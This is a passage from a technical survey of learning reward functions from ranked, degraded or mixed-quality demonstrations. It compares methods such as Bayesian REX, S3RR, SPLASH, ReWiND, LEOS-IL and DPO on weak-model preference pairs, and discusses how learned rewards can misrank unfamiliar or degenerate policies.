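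The itch-scratching task remained unsolved even when the network had every relevant input, no irrelevant ones and perfect labels. The robot has to touch the target, move a minimum distance from the last contact and limit its force. The network did not learn how these conditions combine. Performance improved sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched, which amounts to giving the network most of the answer.

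In all these cases, test accuracy gives little warning because the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. The rewards' errors occur in states that only the trained policy visits, as in the stairwell example for Theorem 1.

Tien and colleagues tried to remedy the problem by penalising the policy for leaving the training data. They trained a discriminator to recognise unfamiliar states and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward. Performance became even worse, because the policy learned to exploit the discriminator as well. They suggest that other forms of the penalty might work.

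### Sampling many rewards instead of one

Bayesian REX measures how much a policy's value varies across the reward functions that fit the ranking. If some give it a high value and others a very low one, the ranking does not determine whether the policy is good.

The method first trains a network to describe each Atari screen with 64 features, $\phi(s)$. The training combines T-REX's ranking loss with four tasks that need no labels:

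- inferring which action led from one screen to the next
- predicting the next screen
- estimating how far apart in time two screens are
- reconstructing the screen from its features

Brown and colleagues then freeze the features and treat the reward as a weighted sum, $w\cdot\phi(s)$. The probability of a set of weights depends on how well it explains the ranking:

$$P(w\mid\text{ranking})\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\frac{e^{\lambda\, w\cdot\mu(\tau_j)}}{e^{\lambda\, w\cdot\mu(\tau_i)}+e^{\lambda\, w\cdot\mu(\tau_j)}}.$$

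Here $P(w)$ is the probability before any ranking, $\mu(\tau)$ is the sum of the features along a trajectory, and $\lambda$ sets how much to trust the labels. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, proposes small changes to $w$ and accepts or rejects them so that better-fitting weights appear more often. The feature sums never change, so each proposal needs only a few multiplications. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop, whereas standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours of reinforcement learning for a single sample.

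To evaluate a policy, Bayesian REX measures its average feature counts $\mu(\pi)$ and computes the return $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$ for every sampled weight vector $w$. The lower bound is the 5th percentile of these returns, so the policy does at least that well under 95% of the sampled rewards. Brown and colleagues call it a 95% confidence bound, but it covers the true return only if the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the 64 features, the labels follow the ranking model, and the samples represent the posterior well. The features are the same in every sample and only the weights vary, so if the network encodes survival and good play as the same feature, no choice of weights can separate them.

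Brown and colleagues tested the lower bound on Beam Rider with a policy that does nothing. It scored no points but survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best partly trained agent. The idle policy's predicted reward per step was 0.001, against the agent's 0.019, so its high total came entirely from the length of the episode. Some of the sampled rewards made an idle step slightly good and others made it slightly bad. Over almost 100,000 steps these small differences added up, which pulled the idle policy's lower bound down to −1,557, far below the agent's 31.5.

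Brown and colleagues also recorded four human demonstrations of Beam Rider, all 1,000 steps long, so length could not explain differences in their bounds. In one, the player sought out enemy bullets, and in another, the player moved and fired as usual but tried not to hit anything. The bounds ranked all four correctly, with the attempt to miss everything (2.4) below an honest but poor attempt (4.5). The learned reward for this game therefore depended on more than survival or the appearance of playing.

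The bound worked less well in Breakout, where the idle policy never releases the ball. The table compares this policy with the weakest and strongest of four partly trained agents and with an agent trained on the most probable reward. The last two columns are explained below.

| Breakout policy | True score | Mean predicted return | Lower bound | Mean after two more rankings | Bound after two more rankings |
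|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest agent | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Strongest agent | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Judged by the bound, the idle policy at first looked safer than the weakest agent and far safer than the one that scored 401 points. Someone who rejected policies with a low bound would have discarded the best of the four. Brown and colleagues suggest this was probably because the best demonstration scored only 32, so no recording showed a player hitting the top layers of bricks, and the ranking could not rule out that only the lower layers should be hit. A low bound therefore indicates that a policy is unfamiliar, which may mean that it exploits the reward or that it plays much better than the demonstrator.

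To resolve the uncertainty, Brown and colleagues added one run from the high-scoring agent, ranked above all twelve demonstrations, and one idle run, ranked below them. They then sampled again, and the new bounds, shown in the last two columns, put all four policies in the right order. The fix needed only two more runs, but someone had to judge which unfamiliar behaviour was good, using information from outside the original ranking. D-REX cannot rank these runs by noise level, because they did not come from its cloned policy.

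## Other ways to produce worse trajectories artificially

D-REX and SSRR make runs worse by replacing some actions with random ones. Some later methods instead train deliberately weak imitators or randomise whole manoeuvres, while others run a noisy policy in a learned simulation or edit videos of successful runs. Each method still needs a basis for ranking one run below another, usually an assumption about how the runs were made.

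### Weaker imitators (S3RR)

Chen and colleagues followed SSRR with S3RR (Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression) because they had two objections to noise. The first is that how much damage noise does depends on when it occurs. Random actions matter much less during two idle seconds at the start of a robot's run than in the middle of a manoeuvre, so two runs with the same noise level can differ greatly in quality.

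The second objection is that a random policy is not the worst one. A HalfCheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backwards gets a lower return. Adding noise to a forward-running policy therefore produces trajectories that range from fast forward motion to almost none. A reward for forward speed and a reward for speed in either direction rank these trajectories identically, but the second would also encourage the robot to run backwards.

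S3RR replaces the noisy policy with several imitators of different quality. It trains each with AIRL, the adversarial method that SSRR uses for its first reward, and handicaps them in one of three ways:

- **Fewer demonstrations.** Four imitators learn from 10, 6, 3 and 1 demonstrations.
- **Smaller networks.** Five imitators have networks with five layers down to one, and each layer has only four units in HalfCheetah and eight in Ant.
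- **Sparser weights.** The training objective subtracts $\lambda\|\phi\|_1$, where $\|\phi\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the policy network's weights. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more weights to zero. Five imitators use values from 0.01 to 100.

The size of the handicap, scaled from 0 to 1, replaces ε. S3RR then fits SSRR's curve and trains the reward as before. It needs a separate AIRL run for each handicap level, so training compute grows with the number of levels.

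The table compares the three versions with SSRR. The correlations between learned and true returns are averages over five trials. The policy returns come from the reward with the highest correlation, as in the SSRR paper. The best demonstration had a return of 1,246 in HalfCheetah and 1,559 in Ant.

| Method | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah policy | Ant correlation | Ant policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
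| S3RR, fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| S3RR, smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| S3RR, sparser weights | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

In HalfCheetah, sparser weights led to a return that was 644% of the best demonstration's, compared with 229% for SSRR. The S3RR policy's return was therefore 2.8 times SSRR's. The paper describes it as 415% better, which is the difference between the two percentages. The comparison is also inexact because the SSRR scores match those in the original SSRR paper, where the agents learned from different demonstrations.

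In Ant, all three versions scored below the average demonstration (1,298), and their returns were within 12 points of each other. The standard Ant task gives one point for each step the robot stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points. The three policies may have learned to do little more than stand still, though the paper does not describe their behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also report that the assumed order did not hold in Ant. The imitator with $\lambda=100$, supposedly the worst, performed well, while the one with $\lambda=10$ acted randomly. Noise changes a single policy gradually, but each handicapped imitator comes from its own training run, which can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to its handicap.

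Handicaps don't solve the problem of habits either. An imitator with a tiny network might learn to drive the cart forward without learning the demonstrator's habit of knocking the door. Knocks would then be most common among the best imitators, so S3RR would tend to reward knocking, just as D-REX does.

### Wrong manoeuvres (SPLASH)

In SPLASH, Crowley and colleagues apply noise to decisions instead of steering. Each team in their capture-the-flag game has two boats, and a boat scores by grabbing the opponents' flag and bringing it home without being tagged.

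They built on D-REX rather than SSRR for two reasons. AIRL, which SSRR uses, takes a lot of compute and tends to do badly on complex problems. SSRR's user also has to choose the shape of the noise-performance curve in advance, which may bias the returns it assigns. The second reason is weaker, since Cui and colleagues found that the sigmoid had no consistent advantage over other decreasing curves.

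The clone picks one of seven ready-made manoeuvres, such as flanking, retreating or tagging an opponent, and noise replaces some of these picks with random ones. The resulting runs contain errors of judgement, such as guarding the flag when the boat should attack, which are closer to the mistakes of a person who can steer but plans badly. They are still not very lifelike, because the noise formula draws a new manoeuvre at each of the simulator's ten time steps per second. A noisy boat may therefore keep switching between plans, while a person usually follows a bad plan for a while.

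SPLASH discards pairs whose ranking contradicts the game's score or result. This removes wrong rankings, but it does not help if noise makes a bad habit rarer and also makes the games go worse, because those pairs are ranked correctly and are kept.

Two additions to the loss function deal with games in which a team's position can worsen. The first pushes the final state's reward above the starting state's if the team wins, and below it if the team loses. As written, the term for a won game levels off at zero, but the term for a lost game can keep falling as the network lowers the final reward, so lost games could dominate training. The second penalises abrupt changes in reward between successive sampled states, because the network never trains on the states in between.

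Crowley and colleagues tested extrapolation by training SPLASH and D-REX on 100 runs at each of four noise levels from 0.5 to 1, plus idle runs ranked last. They withheld all runs at lower noise levels and any run that won by more than two captures. Each method used 256,000 training pairs, and SPLASH also predicted the true score better than D-REX on the withheld runs.

This is an easier test than surpassing the demonstrator, because the withheld runs came from the same clone with less noise. Some of them may have scored higher than any human game, but the clone's games could continue to ten captures, whereas the human games stopped when a team reached two.

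Crowley and colleagues also plotted the learned rewards over a single game. SPLASH's reward rose when the team scored and fell when its opponents did, while D-REX's fluctuated too much to show either change clearly. Removing individual parts of SPLASH made its reward noisier.

Finally, they ran three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston. The SPLASH team lost one (1–2), won one (2–1) and drew one (2–2). The paper presents these results as a sign that SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for tasks of real-world complexity, but the boats used the cloned policy, not one trained on the learned reward. Several times, the current pushed an attacking boat out of bounds and forced it to return to base, a failure that has little to do with choosing the wrong manoeuvre.

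### Noise in a learned simulation

Random actions can be slow and unsafe on a physical robot, though they are harmless in a video game. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* introduces MoP-RL, which runs the noisy clone inside a *dynamics model*, a neural network that predicts how each action will change the state. The network learns from exploratory runs, in which the agent either acts at random or receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

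MoP-RL ranks the simulated runs as D-REX does, comparing runs that begin in the same state. This ranking produces an initial reward, which MoP-RL then refines using a user's comparisons between pairs of planned trajectories. In the experiments, the user was a program that made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were too close to rank.

The clearest test of the noise ranking used a maze that the agent saw only as images. Without demonstrations, MoP-RL reached the goal in 25% of 16 trials. Pre-training on noisy simulated runs based on 10 demonstrations raised this to 69%, with the same number of real runs and comparisons. The noise ranking may not account for all of the improvement, because pre-training also ranks every demonstration above every run by the clone.

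In a simpler maze, where the agent knew its coordinates, pre-training MoP-RL on two demonstrations reduced the real training runs needed for a perfect score from 30 to 18. PEBBLE, a preference-learning method without a dynamics model, needed 200. These figures exclude exploratory runs, of which MoP-RL used 1,000 and PEBBLE 150, so the totals were 1,018 and 350.

The paper acknowledges that a dynamics model may need a lot of data and suggests sharing that data across several users with different preferences. If both methods can reuse their exploratory runs, $n$ users require $1000+18n$ runs with MoP-RL and $150+200n$ with PEBBLE, so MoP-RL needs fewer runs in total when there are five or more users.

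Training a dynamics model just to avoid D-REX's noisy runs would rarely reduce the number of runs needed. D-REX used 100 noisy runs per task, while the dynamics models in this paper needed 1,000 to 5,000 trajectories. The model is worthwhile because MoP-RL also uses it for planning and producing the pairs it shows to the user. The model can also make learning safer if the exploratory runs are safe.

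The simulation adds another mismatch, because noise takes the agent to unusual states, where a learned model is likely to be least accurate. If the cart rarely touches a door in the model's training data, the model may predict that the cart glides through. The noisy run then lacks the knock that should have made it worse. The paper does not compare rewards learned from simulated noisy runs with rewards learned from real ones.

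### Rewound videos

Recent robot reward models take a video and a written instruction and estimate how well the robot is carrying out the task. Developers train them on large collections of mostly successful recordings, so they have to find or make failures. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, which requires no cloned policy or extra robot time.

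ReWiND labels frame $t$ of a $T$-frame demonstration with progress $t/T$. To simulate a failure, it stops the video at a random frame and appends some of the preceding frames in reverse order, with falling labels. For example, if a 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup stops at frame 60 and then rewinds by 20 frames, progress rises to 0.6 and falls back to 0.4. The robot seems to take hold of the cup and then lose it. ReWiND also pairs videos with unrelated instructions and labels their progress as zero.

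Rewinding does not change the label of any individual frame. Frame 50 has progress 0.5 whether the video reaches it forwards or backwards, so a model given one frame at a time would learn nothing new. But ReWiND's model takes the whole video up to the current frame as input. In unedited demonstrations, more frames always mean more progress, so the model could learn to just count frames, a shortcut that rewinding removes.

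Zhang and colleagues tested whether rewinding helps a reward model judge failures that an agent produced itself. For each of 17 simulated tasks that the reward model had not trained on, they collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts from different stages of an agent's training. They checked whether the model's average scores put the three groups in the right order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order, averaged 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. This is good evidence that artificial failures can help a model recognise real ones, although the study did not compare rewinding with training on recorded failures.

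Policies trained with ReWiND's reward reached a 79% success rate on eight new simulated tasks, about twice that of the best competing reward model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success across five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person told the robot when it had succeeded, which earned it a bonus. These experiments also did not include a version without rewinding, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the artificial failures.

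Every frame of a rewound video comes from a success, so the cup never tips over, rolls off the table or ends up in the wrong place. Even a simple drop looks different, because a cup that slips falls while the gripper stays up, but in the rewound video the gripper carries it back down. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that real setbacks unfold forwards in time. Zhang and colleagues argue that physically impossible sequences do no harm because they will never occur when the model is in use. That may be true, but it doesn't address real failures that rewinding cannot produce.

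Labelling progress by time also assumes that the demonstrator is always getting closer to the goal. If the cart always hits a door at 8 metres, the collision counts as progress. ReWiND assumes successful, high-quality demonstrations, so unlike D-REX it is not designed to correct a flawed demonstrator.

### Changed instructions and shortened videos

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, object that rewinding ignores what the demonstration shows. They keep the video and change the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a cup on a plate becomes a failure if the new instruction is to put the cup in the sink. They also cut successful videos short to show partial progress. The two techniques produced 54,135 examples in total. Each episode receives a score from 1 to 5.

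Lee and colleagues trained two models on this data and on real robot trials from the RoboArena project. The models ranked first and fourth of 22 on the paper's own benchmark, but the benchmark also contains relabelled and shortened videos, so the scores partly reflect familiarity with this kind of failure. Reinforcement learning on a real robot was a better test. Rewards from the larger model led to more success than those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model from Google, but less than rewards given by a person.

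Changing the instruction does not always turn a success into a failure. A robot that puts a cup on a shelf has also carried out the instruction "pick up the cup". *CounterAlign* (2026) uses a similar technique and warns that treating every relabelled example as a failure would add systematic errors to the reward. It uses similarity measures to limit this problem.

Even with correct labels, these examples mostly show a robot competently doing a different task. A model trained on them learns to distinguish between tasks, but many real failures are clumsy or incomplete attempts at the right task. Other systems imitate such failures by disturbing the robot's actions or by generating failed attempts with a learned simulator. Liang and colleagues consider these imitations more realistic, but warn that a reward model may learn to detect signs of the disturbance instead of the failure.

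### Comparisons with real failures

Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models and general-purpose AI models on 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. Annotators had marked when each task moved forward and when it was set back. None detected setbacks reliably. The general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1 score, 0.366 out of 1. F1 penalises both missed setbacks and false alarms.

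The smaller RoboReward model detected only 4% of the setbacks and had an F1 score of 0.072, the lowest of the specialised models. The test put it at a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues designed the model to grade complete episodes, and its five-point scale is too coarse to register most changes from one second to the next. It was much better at judging whole runs. Its highest-scoring tenth of runs contained about twice the share of fully completed tasks found in a random selection. Its training may therefore be adequate for picking out good recordings, but not for guiding a policy step by step.

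VLAC-Cut, the best specialised model with a single camera view, had an F1 score of 0.272. Its training data included failures, setbacks and recoveries, which may have helped. But comparing it with the smaller RoboReward model does not isolate the effect of the data, because VLAC-Cut is several times larger and differs in other ways. VLAC-Cut also missed most cases in which a robot achieved part of a task and then undid it. Liang and colleagues did not test ReWiND.

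*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, although the model it trains predicts the results of a robot's actions, not rewards. One version learned from 140 failures by a robot policy, and another from 140 artificial failures made by replaying demonstrations and changing the actions partway through. Both versions had the same number of failures per task, the same 580 successful replays and the same amount of training.

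The artificial failures reduced unwarranted optimism more than the policy's failures did. The original model's rate was 79.1%, which fell to 66.9% with the policy's failures and to 46.9% with the artificial ones.

One possible reason is that an artificial failure matches the demonstration until the change, which makes the cause of the failure easier to identify. For 69 of the policy's failures, there was a success from the same starting position, but the actions differed from the first step. D-REX's noisy runs have a similar disadvantage because their random actions are spread over the whole run. The paper cautions that its comparison does not show that policy failures are ineffective in general.

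Real and artificial labels can also complement each other. *Event2Reward* (2026) labels progress in demonstrations by time and adds judgements of whether particular events in successful, flawed and failed runs moved the task forward or back. The time labels set the overall scale, and the judgements correct local changes. With the same amount of training, combining the two improved success on 40 simulated tasks and six real ones.

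## Rankings from real differences in quality

Many demonstration datasets already contain better and worse runs, because the demonstrator was still learning or because several people with different skill levels took part. A learner can use those differences instead of deliberately degraded demonstrations, but it still requires some indication of which runs are better.

### Ordering runs by date

If a demonstrator improves with practice, its runs can be ranked by date, without anyone having to judge them. Brown and colleagues tested this in the T-REX paper on the locomotion runs from their main experiments, which came from copies of a PPO agent saved during training. They ranked the runs by when the agent produced them instead of by true return, and left the rest of the method unchanged. The table gives the distance travelled, with standard deviations for the two trained policies.

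| Task and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, ranking by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 ± 1.9 | 51.4 ± 4.5 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 ± 11.0 | 54.9 ± 2.3 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 ± 3.8 | 154.7 ± 57.4 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 ± 3.2 | 10.7 ± 3.8 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 ± 1.7 | 11.4 ± 0.6 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 11.2 ± 0.6 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 ± 2.9 | 5.6 ± 5.9 |
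| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 ± 2.5 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |

Ranking by date beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight sets and the true ranking in four. It failed to beat the best demonstration only on Ant at stage 2, where the agent barely moved. The dates are probably not the main cause, since the true ranking reached only 7.3 there. The T-REX paper reports that the date-ranked policies beat GAIL and BCO everywhere except Ant stage 2, but in its table GAIL also did better on Hopper at stage 3, travelling 12.6 to the date-ranked policy's 11.2.

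The experimenters still used the true reward to choose the runs for each stage, taking the worst by true return. This may have made the test harder, because a run from late in training enters such a set only if it was unusually bad, yet ranking by date places it near the top. The paper doesn't report how many pairs were ordered wrongly by date, so it is unclear how these results relate to T-REX's tolerance of about 15% wrong pairs on Hopper.

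Later runs are not always better. Suppose an agent improves over its first six saved copies and then stays at the same level for the last six. The last six form 15 of the 66 pairs, and about half of these will be in the wrong order by chance, or 11% of the total. These errors do little harm because the runs are about equally good. A late collapse does more harm. If the twelfth copy is the worst, all 11 pairs that include it (17%) are wrong, including the one that ranks it above the best run.

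Ranking demonstrations by date can capture information about the reward that adding noise cannot. The PPO agent was learning from the true reward, so the changes in its behaviour reflect that reward. D-REX cannot distinguish between the two demonstrators who always knock the same door, one by accident and one for fun. Recordings of their practice might show the difference, because the one who does it by accident would probably knock fewer doors over time. If that driver's practice runs cover 6 metres with three knocks, then 8 metres with two, then 10 metres with one, ranking them by date gives metres a positive weight and knocks a negative one.

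This works only for mistakes that the demonstrator notices and corrects. A driver who doesn't notice the door at the far end may cover 1, 5 and then 10 metres with practice, and knock the door only on the last drive. The dates then rank the runs correctly, but the only knock is in the top-ranked run, so T-REX would tend to reward knocking the door. D-REX makes the same error when noise stops the cart before it reaches the door.

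### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When several people provide recordings, no date or noise level may be available to rank them. *Imitating the Imperfect* presents a method for this case, LEOS-IL, which estimates how skilled each demonstrator is from the recordings themselves. It does not assume that noise lowers performance. Instead it assumes that everyone mixes the same two kinds of behaviour in different proportions:

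$$\rho_i(s,a)=\alpha_i\,\rho^{*}(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{-}(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distribution of demonstrator $i$'s state-action pairs, $\rho^{*}$ is the distribution under an optimal policy, and $\rho^{-}$ is the distribution under an unknown worse policy. The expertise $\alpha_i$ is the share of the demonstrator's pairs that come from the optimal policy. The worse policy can be anything, including one with a consistent bad habit. ILEED, an earlier method for demonstrators of varying expertise, models the worse part as random actions, which is closer to D-REX's noise.

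We can use differences in expertise to tell which pairs are good. Suppose two drivers provide equal amounts of data, with expertise 0.9 and 0.1. Then 90% of the optimal pairs come from the first driver and 90% of the suboptimal pairs come from the second. A classifier trained to predict which driver produced a pair therefore also separates good pairs from bad ones.

LEOS-IL makes this exact. Let $x$ be a pair's *optimality score*, the probability that it came from the optimal policy if half of all pairs did. If demonstrator $i$ supplied $n_i$ pairs, then

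$$P(\text{demonstrator } i\mid s,a)\;\propto\; n_i\big[\alpha_i x+(1-\alpha_i)(1-x)\big].$$

A network outputs $x$, and training adjusts it until this formula predicts the demonstrators as well as possible. The expertise levels $\alpha_i$ are also unknown, so the method starts with random values, trains the network, resets each $\alpha_i$ to the share of that demonstrator's pairs with $x$ above 0.5, and repeats. If the estimated levels end up nearly identical, it restarts with new random values.

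Replacing every $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ and every $x$ with $1-x$ leaves the formula unchanged, so the recordings fit equally well if the best demonstrators are really the worst. Pan and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by asking an expert to check five state-action pairs, and find that one pair is usually enough. The expert's answer serves as the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

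In a second stage, reinforcement learning trains a policy on the reward $-\log(1-x)$. Unlike T-REX and D-REX, LEOS-IL keeps updating the reward as the policy reaches new states. It trains the network to give low scores to the agent's own behaviour, and repeatedly relabels the highest-scoring share $k$ of the recorded pairs as optimal.

### Results with mixed demonstrators

Pan and colleagues built six artificial demonstrators for each of four locomotion tasks by mixing pairs from a fully trained agent with pairs from an early copy of it. Each demonstrator supplied 5,000 pairs. Expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in a harder one. The table compares LEOS-IL with GAIL trained on the optimal pairs alone, which requires labels that LEOS-IL does not have.

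| Task | Fully trained agent | Early copy | LEOS-IL, wide range | GAIL on optimal pairs, wide range | LEOS-IL, low expertise | GAIL on optimal pairs, low expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,266 | 6,085 | 5,660 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 4,030 | 8,751 | 9,278 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 42 | 305 | 294 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 5,639 | 554 | 3,959 | 3,703 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

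In the wide-range test, LEOS-IL scored at least twice as high as each of the five methods that had no optimality labels, including ILEED and GAIL trained on all the data. It came close to GAIL trained on the optimal pairs, and sometimes outperformed it. LEOS-IL's estimates of expertise were almost exact.

These results concern finding the best behaviour in the data, not exceeding it. LEOS-IL never matched the fully trained agent that supplied the optimal pairs. On HalfCheetah in the wide-range test, it scored below the data's average of 9,989. GAIL, given only the optimal pairs, also fell short of that average, so LEOS-IL's low score cannot be due only to poor identification of good behaviour.

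The harder test also depended on a number that a real user would not know. Pan and colleagues set $k$ to the true share of optimal pairs, 0.1. On Ant, the average return fell from 5,932 to 3,663 when $k$ was raised to 0.15, and to 1,757 when it was raised to 0.2. The first stage had estimated an average expertise of about 0.2 on this task, so a user relying on that estimate would have chosen the worst of these settings. Lowering $k$ to 0.05 barely reduced the return (5,888), so guessing low is safer.

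All six demonstrators also fit the model by construction, since they mixed the same two policies. Real people have different weaknesses, which may have nothing in common. The method also assumes that some pairs almost certainly belong to only one of the two policies. An experiment with human drivers or players would test both assumptions, but the paper's experiments use only trained agents.

### When every demonstrator makes the same mistake

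LEOS-IL learns from differences between demonstrators, so it has trouble with a mistake that all of them make. Suppose six drivers all bump into the door beside the starting point. The bump is equally common in everyone's data, so it scores 0.5, which marks it as neither good nor bad. No recording shows a driver passing the door without hitting it, so that behaviour can occur only in the agent's own runs. The second stage trains the network to score those runs low, so the learned reward may favour the bump.

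The outcome is worse if the door is at the far end, because only skilled drivers get that far. The knock then becomes a sign of skill and gets a high score.

Other methods weight the demonstrations by how much the learner should trust them. IC-GAIL needs people to supply confidence labels. Confidence-aware imitation learning (Zhang, Cao and colleagues) instead learns the weights together with the policy, using a second loss that tracks how well the policy performs. Weighting helps when some recordings are free of the mistake, but if every drive contains at least one knock, so does every weighted average of the drives. The second loss could expose the mistake only if it contained information about knocks from another source.

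T-REX has an advantage here when the mistake varies in severity. If some drives have one knock and others two, and a person ranks the cleaner drives higher, T-REX can learn to penalize knocks and so score a drive with none higher still. If every drive has exactly one knock, T-REX cannot correct the mistake either.

### Preferences between two weak language models

Research on language models has produced a close relative of these methods. A language model is a policy that gives a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it to reproduce example responses, so it corresponds to behavioural cloning. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) instead trains it on pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, by minimising

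$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l))}},\qquad \hat r(y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a copy of the model before training, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to it. The DPO loss is T-REX's pairwise ranking loss with $\hat r$ in place of the predicted return. But DPO adjusts the policy directly, without a reward network or a reinforcement learning stage, so nobody can test the reward before a policy learns from it.

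Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether such pairs can improve a model when both responses come from weaker models. They started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that averages 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. For each of about 271,000 prompts, they generated one response with a small model and another with an even smaller one from the same family. They always marked the larger model's response as preferred, so the ranking came from model size rather than noise level.

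| Preferred over rejected | Preferred model's own average | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | not applicable | 63.0 |

The best of these sets matched the original Tülu 3 data, which used much larger models to write the responses and GPT-4o to judge them. GPT-4o agreed with the ranking by size on 80.5% of pairs. When Geng and colleagues replaced the size ranking with GPT-4o's labels, the average was 62.9, so removing the apparent errors did not help.

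Some of the preferred models were better at mathematics than the Tülu model. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and Qwen 1.5B scored 41.6, against 31.2 for Tülu. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating a model that is better at mathematics. But on the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K, training on Llama 3B's responses raised Tülu's score from 76.0 to 81.5, although Llama 3B itself scored 75.7.

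Another experiment removed this possibility by using the model's own responses as the preferred ones. Llama 3.1 8B initially averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to prefer its own responses over those of a related 3B model raised the average to 64.3, while reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2 and fine-tuning on its own responses lowered it to 62.7. This resembles D-REX, which also ranks a policy's ordinary behaviour above a degraded version. The improvement is small, and much of the larger effect in the main experiment may depend on having another model to learn from.

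The parallel with T-REX is limited because T-REX's policy has to learn good behaviour from the reward, whereas the Tülu model already had abilities that the models supplying the responses lacked. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the Tülu model scored 29.6 before DPO, while Qwen 3B scored 15.7. A final average above Qwen 3B's is therefore not enough to show extrapolation, and the relevant comparison is with the Tülu model's own average before DPO.

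### How preference pairs can mislead

A comparison shows which direction is better, but not how far to go. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per response before this training. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but using DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. The experiment counted more headings as better, so this was a success by its definition, but the result would have been useless to someone who merely preferred three headings to two.

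Some correct rankings also made the model worse. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model separately on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, which had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Gains generally grew with the gap in quality, up to a gap of about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. But training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's responses over those of the 32B or 14B model left its average score lower than before.

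In those two cases, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell during training. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two probabilities. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, since training then makes good responses less likely. T-REX avoids this problem because lowering the predicted returns of two runs does not by itself change what the policy does.

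Geng and colleagues also prove when learning from two weak teachers works in a simple setting. The student and both teachers are linear classifiers, each represented by a vector, and a classifier is more accurate the smaller its angle to the true vector. Let $a_0$, $a_c$ and $a_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Scale each vector to length one, and let $u_0$, $u_c$ and $u_r$ be the parts perpendicular to the true vector, which represent the classifiers' errors. On average, training moves the student in the direction of the better teacher's vector minus the worse one's. It starts to help if

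$$(a_c-a_r)(1-a_0^2)\;>\;a_0\,u_0\cdot(u_c-u_r).$$

The left side grows with the gap between the teachers. The right side measures how much more the better teacher shares the student's errors than the worse one does. Errors that both teachers share equally cancel out, so training neither reinforces nor corrects them.

If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, the condition holds as long as the better teacher's alignment with the student's error exceeds the worse teacher's by less than 0.20, on a scale where 1 is complete alignment. This limit is much tighter for stronger students, falling to 0.04 for one that is 95% accurate.

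Geng and colleagues argue that overlap is rarely a problem, because random errors are almost perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs help the 80% student. But language models learn from similar text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If larger models share a misconception that smaller ones are too weak to express, preferring the larger model's responses would reinforce it, just as ranking longer drives higher can reinforce a knock at the far end of the corridor.

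### A person's writing above a model's earlier attempts

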